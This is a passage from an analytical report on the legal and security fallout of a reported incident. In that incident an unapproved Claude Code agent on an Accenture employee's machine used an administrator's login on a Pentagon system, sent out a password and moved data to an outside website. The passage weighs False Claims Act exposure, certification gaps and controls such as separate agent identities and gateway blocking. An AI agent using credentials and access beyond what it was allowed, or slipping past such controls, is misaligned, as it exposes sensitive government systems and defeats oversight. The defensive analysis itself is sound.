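Accenture's size also makes debarment unlikely. WIRED reports, and Bot Mutiny repeats, that the company has more than $3.5 billion in federal contracts, including nearly $605 million with the Defense Department. The *2026 Top 100* (2026), a ranking of federal contractors by the trade publication Washington Technology, lists its federal revenue as $4.96 billion, including $1.27 billion from defence. The two counts evidently measure different things, so the higher figures don't reflect growth.

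Contract totals depend heavily on the counting method. Bloomberg Government's *Accenture Retains $1.4 Billion IT Award to Support Army Corps* (2026) reports that in June, Accenture's federal unit kept a $1.4 billion order to run information technology for the Army Corps of Engineers after a rival's protest failed. That order alone is more than twice the $605 million figure, but a spending database may list it under the General Services Administration, which made the award. An order's headline value is also often far more than the government has committed to spend so far.

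Washington Technology puts federal work at about 7% of Accenture's worldwide revenue of $69.7 billion. A suspension would severely damage the federal unit, which has about 13,000 staff, and hurt the agencies that depend on it. The parent company would have a bad year.

### False Claims Act cases

The Justice Department has used the False Claims Act against contractors with poor cybersecurity since 2022. To win, the government has to prove that a company sought payment with a false claim or statement, that the company knew it was false, and that the falsehood was important to the decision to pay. Deliberately ignoring or recklessly disregarding the truth counts as knowing it. The company can owe three times the government's loss plus a penalty for each false claim.

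In a typical cybersecurity case, a company bills for work without having the protections its contract requires. No hacker has to be involved. Mayer Brown (2026) describes an $8.4 million settlement from May 2025 over alleged failures to meet the DFARS clause and a more basic security rule. A company that had bought the contractor's cybersecurity business was also liable.

One of the larger settlements so far came on 3 November 2026, when ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace settled for $13 million. The companies had contracts with the Army, the Missile Defense Agency and NASA. *Defense and aerospace firm settles with government* (Starks, 2026) reports the allegation that they billed these agencies between 2018 and 2024 while knowing they hadn't met the agencies' cybersecurity requirements. They allegedly stored sensitive data with an outside cloud company without proper safeguards and lacked up-to-date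 security plans. Ingersoll Rand, which bought ILC Dover in June 2024, says the problems were fixed by October 2024 and that the settlement includes no admission of liability.

The whistleblower, ILC's former director of cybersecurity, will receive $2.35 million, about 18% of the total. The law lets private citizens sue on the government's behalf and keep a share, so a company that hides a problem could be sued by its own employees.

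Smaller settlements are also common. Honeywell Aerospace agreed to pay $2,042,518 over a Defense Department contract, according to the Justice Department's *Honeywell Aerospace Inc. Agrees to Pay Over $2M* (2026).

#### Whether such a case would fit here

A company does not commit fraud just because an employee breaks its rules. If Accenture had reasonable controls and its managers learned of the agent only after two months, the government would have trouble showing that the company knowingly made false claims during those months.

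The period after the discovery could be more dangerous for the company. In a hypothetical case, managers learn in July that the agent sent out an administrator's password. They decide not to tell the Pentagon, then send an invoice certifying that the firm has met the contract's terms. The government could argue that they knew the certification was false, though it would still have to show that the breach mattered to the decision to pay. A report filed on time would undercut most of that argument, which is one reason the missing incident report is so important.

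WIRED's story also reduced the number of people who could sue. Courts generally dismiss a private suit that repeats allegations already in the news, unless the person suing is an original source of the information. So a reader of the story probably couldn't bring a case, but one of WIRED's sources might be able to. No outlet has reported that any of them has sued.

#### Accenture's federal record

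A case that involves Accenture's federal business more directly is already in the courts. In December 2025 a grand jury indicted a former senior manager for major government fraud, wire fraud and obstructing federal audits. The manager allegedly misled agencies, from March 2020 to at least November 2021, about the security of a cloud platform that the Army and other government customers used. The Justice Department's *Senior Manager for Government Contractor Charged in Cybersecurity Fraud Scheme* (2025) doesn't name the employer, but SecurityWeek identifies it as Accenture and links the charges to investigations the company disclosed in 2023.

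SecurityWeek reports that the indictment alleges the manager falsely claimed the platform had the required access controls, logging and monitoring. These are only allegations, and the charges are against the manager. Accenture's voluntary disclosure makes its spokesperson's claim that it complied with its obligations in the Pentagon case slightly more credible. The outcome may also have made staff more nervous about the consequences of reporting.

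Whistleblower suits can cost much more than the recent cybersecurity settlements. Accenture paid $63.675 million to end an older one. But the Justice Department quotes a prosecutor on "fraudulent business practices" in that case, so it is a poor guide to what an AI incident might cost.

### Whether certification would have covered it

The Pentagon's Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) programme checks contractors' security before something goes wrong. For most companies that handle CUI, the standard is the 110 security requirements in NIST SP 800-171. The DFARS clause already required contractors to meet them, and CMMC adds a way to check whether they do.

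Phase 1 began in November 2025 and relies mainly on self-assessment. Phase 2 was due to start on 10 November 2026 and would have required certification by outside assessors on contracts involving CUI. On 13 July the Pentagon suspended Phase 2 and began a 60-day review. In a memo, the chief information officer called the programme "structurally incompatible" with the aim of bringing in more suppliers quickly. According to Mayer Brown, the officer blamed high costs and a shortage of assessors for driving small businesses and newcomers away from defence work.

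The self-assessments and some government assessments stayed in force. Sixty days from the announcement was 11 September. Unless the Pentagon has since lifted the suspension, contractors can still win contracts involving controlled unclassified information (CUI) without the outside certificate that Phase 2 would have required.

The pause did not affect the reported incident, because Phase 2 would have started twelve days after WIRED published its story, and the agent was gone by then.

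CMMC probably wouldn't have covered the Pentagon system. The programme applies to contractors' own systems and excludes federal systems that a contractor runs for the government. The DFARS clause excludes less, because it can still apply when a contractor operates a government system. But if the agent ran on an Accenture laptop that held CUI, CMMC should have covered the laptop.

The NIST requirements include controlling connections to outside systems, restricting which software can run, and blocking network traffic unless there is a reason to allow it. Doing all of this properly would have stopped Claude Code from starting on the laptop or from reaching Anthropic. But an assessor checks a company's systems only at particular times and can look at only some of its machines, so an employee with administrator rights could install an agent a few days after the company passed.

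Pausing the outside assessments also makes the government rely more on companies to be honest about their own security. Mayer Brown notes that false statements about the NIST requirements have often led to False Claims Act cases. With fewer outside assessors, the government also relies more on whistleblowers, such as ILC's former security chief, to report problems, and whistleblowers usually come forward years after a problem began.

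### What would have stopped the reported sequence

Nobody has confirmed the incident, so the Pentagon shouldn't redesign its networks around it. But employees of many organisations use personal AI accounts at work, so it's worth asking which measures would have interrupted the reported events. The table compares these measures, assuming WIRED's account is true.

| Response | Step it could have stopped | What it would have left open | Main cost |
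|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter bans | Connecting the personal account, if the employee obeyed | Everything, if the employee didn't | Staff hide their tools, and lose useful ones |
| Approved coding tools | The reason for using a personal account | Use of an administrator's login, and a transfer by the approved tool | Licences, secure hosting and months of testing |
| Separate identities for agents | Handing over the employee's own login, if systems enforce the separation | Data going to Anthropic | Changes to many login systems, and slower work |
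| Technical blocking | The agent's contact with Anthropic, and the transfer to the website | An agent on a machine outside the Pentagon's gateways | Broken tools and constant requests for exceptions |
| Protection for firms that disclose | Accenture's reported silence at first | The connection, the transfer and most of the two months | Weaker penalties for careless firms |

#### Stricter bans

A new ban would probably have achieved the least, because an employee who ignored or didn't know about the existing rules on unauthorised tools and Anthropic's products might well have ignored or not known about a new one.

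A clearer warning could still help and would take little effort to add. The login page could tell users in one sentence not to connect a personal AI tool, worded so that programmers would recognise that it covers Claude Code. That would address honest mistakes, such as believing that the government's approval of Claude covered every version, and make later excuses harder to believe.

Harsher punishments could backfire, because someone who expects to lose their job for connecting an agent has a strong reason not to tell anyone when the first worrying message appears.

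#### Approved tools

An approved agent would have given the employee a legitimate way to get code written. Providing one is the only one of the five responses that gives programmers something they want, so they are less likely to resist it.

But it wouldn't have fixed the reported login problem, and people might still go back to their own accounts if the approved tool were slow or heavily restricted.

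#### Separate identities

The agent got its access through the employee's password. With a separate identity and its own limited account, it would not have needed that password and could have mapped less of the network.

Creating these accounts isn't enough, because the employee could have ignored them and used their own login. The systems would have to make that difficult, which they could do by ending administrators' sessions quickly and requiring the smart card again before any action that grants access rights or creates a server. An agent can't put a card in a reader, so a person would have to be there.

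That would irritate administrators who start servers all day. It would also break many existing scripts, which would need identities of their own. The Pentagon has so many old login systems that the work would take years, so it makes sense to begin with administrators on systems that hold CUI.

#### Technical blocking

Blocking works even when the employee hasn't read the rules or doesn't care about them. Blocking at the gateway could have stopped both the agent's traffic to Anthropic and the transfer to the third-party website.

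The Pentagon could block the best-known AI services with fairly little effort. That would have been enough in this case if the traffic went through the department's gateways. But a programmer can reach the same models through other companies' cloud services, which the department may need for legitimate work, or run a smaller model on their own machine. Allowing only approved sites would block more of these routes but take far more work, because someone has to review requests for exceptions. If reviews take a week, programmers will look for ways around the gateway.

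Controls on the machine would cover some of what the gateway misses. Software that permits only approved programs would have stopped Claude Code from starting, although an administrator can sometimes change that setting.

#### Protection for firms that disclose

Protection for firms would have applied only after someone discovered the agent, but prompt reporting matters a good deal. If a leaked password still works, each day without a report gives an outsider another day to use it.

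The Justice Department already gives some credit to companies that disclose their own violations. Aero Turbine, a defence contractor, and the private equity firm Gallant Capital Partners agreed to pay $1.75 million over an Air Force contract after disclosing cybersecurity violations themselves. The Justice Department's *California Defense Contractor and Private Equity Firm Agree to Pay $1.75M* reports that the companies received credit for cooperating. They still paid a large sum, so a nervous manager could read the case as encouragement to disclose or as a warning against it. They paid less than ILC, but that doesn't show how much the disclosure saved them, because the contracts and the alleged failures were different.

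The 2026 version of the FAR Council's proposed rule on CUI is slightly more lenient than the 2025 draft. Mayer Brown notes that it drops language specifying contractors' liability for CUI incidents. But a company that misrepresents its security could still lose its contract or face a False Claims Act case.

Stronger protection could include a promise that a firm won't lose a contract over an incident it reports within 72 hours, provided that the report is truthful and the firm hadn't lied about its security beforehand. The Pentagon would then sometimes have to keep working with a careless contractor. It might also get many trivial reports, though hearing early about a harmful agent seems worth receiving 72-hour reports about harmless ones.

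Matt Triner's point about lost contracts concerns companies, but the employee knew about the agent two months before anyone else reportedly did. A promise not to punish staff who quickly admit to connecting an unapproved tool could therefore save more time than any protection for the firm. It would cost very little and work best for people who had made an honest mistake and noticed something odd, but it wouldn't help with someone who saw nothing wrong.
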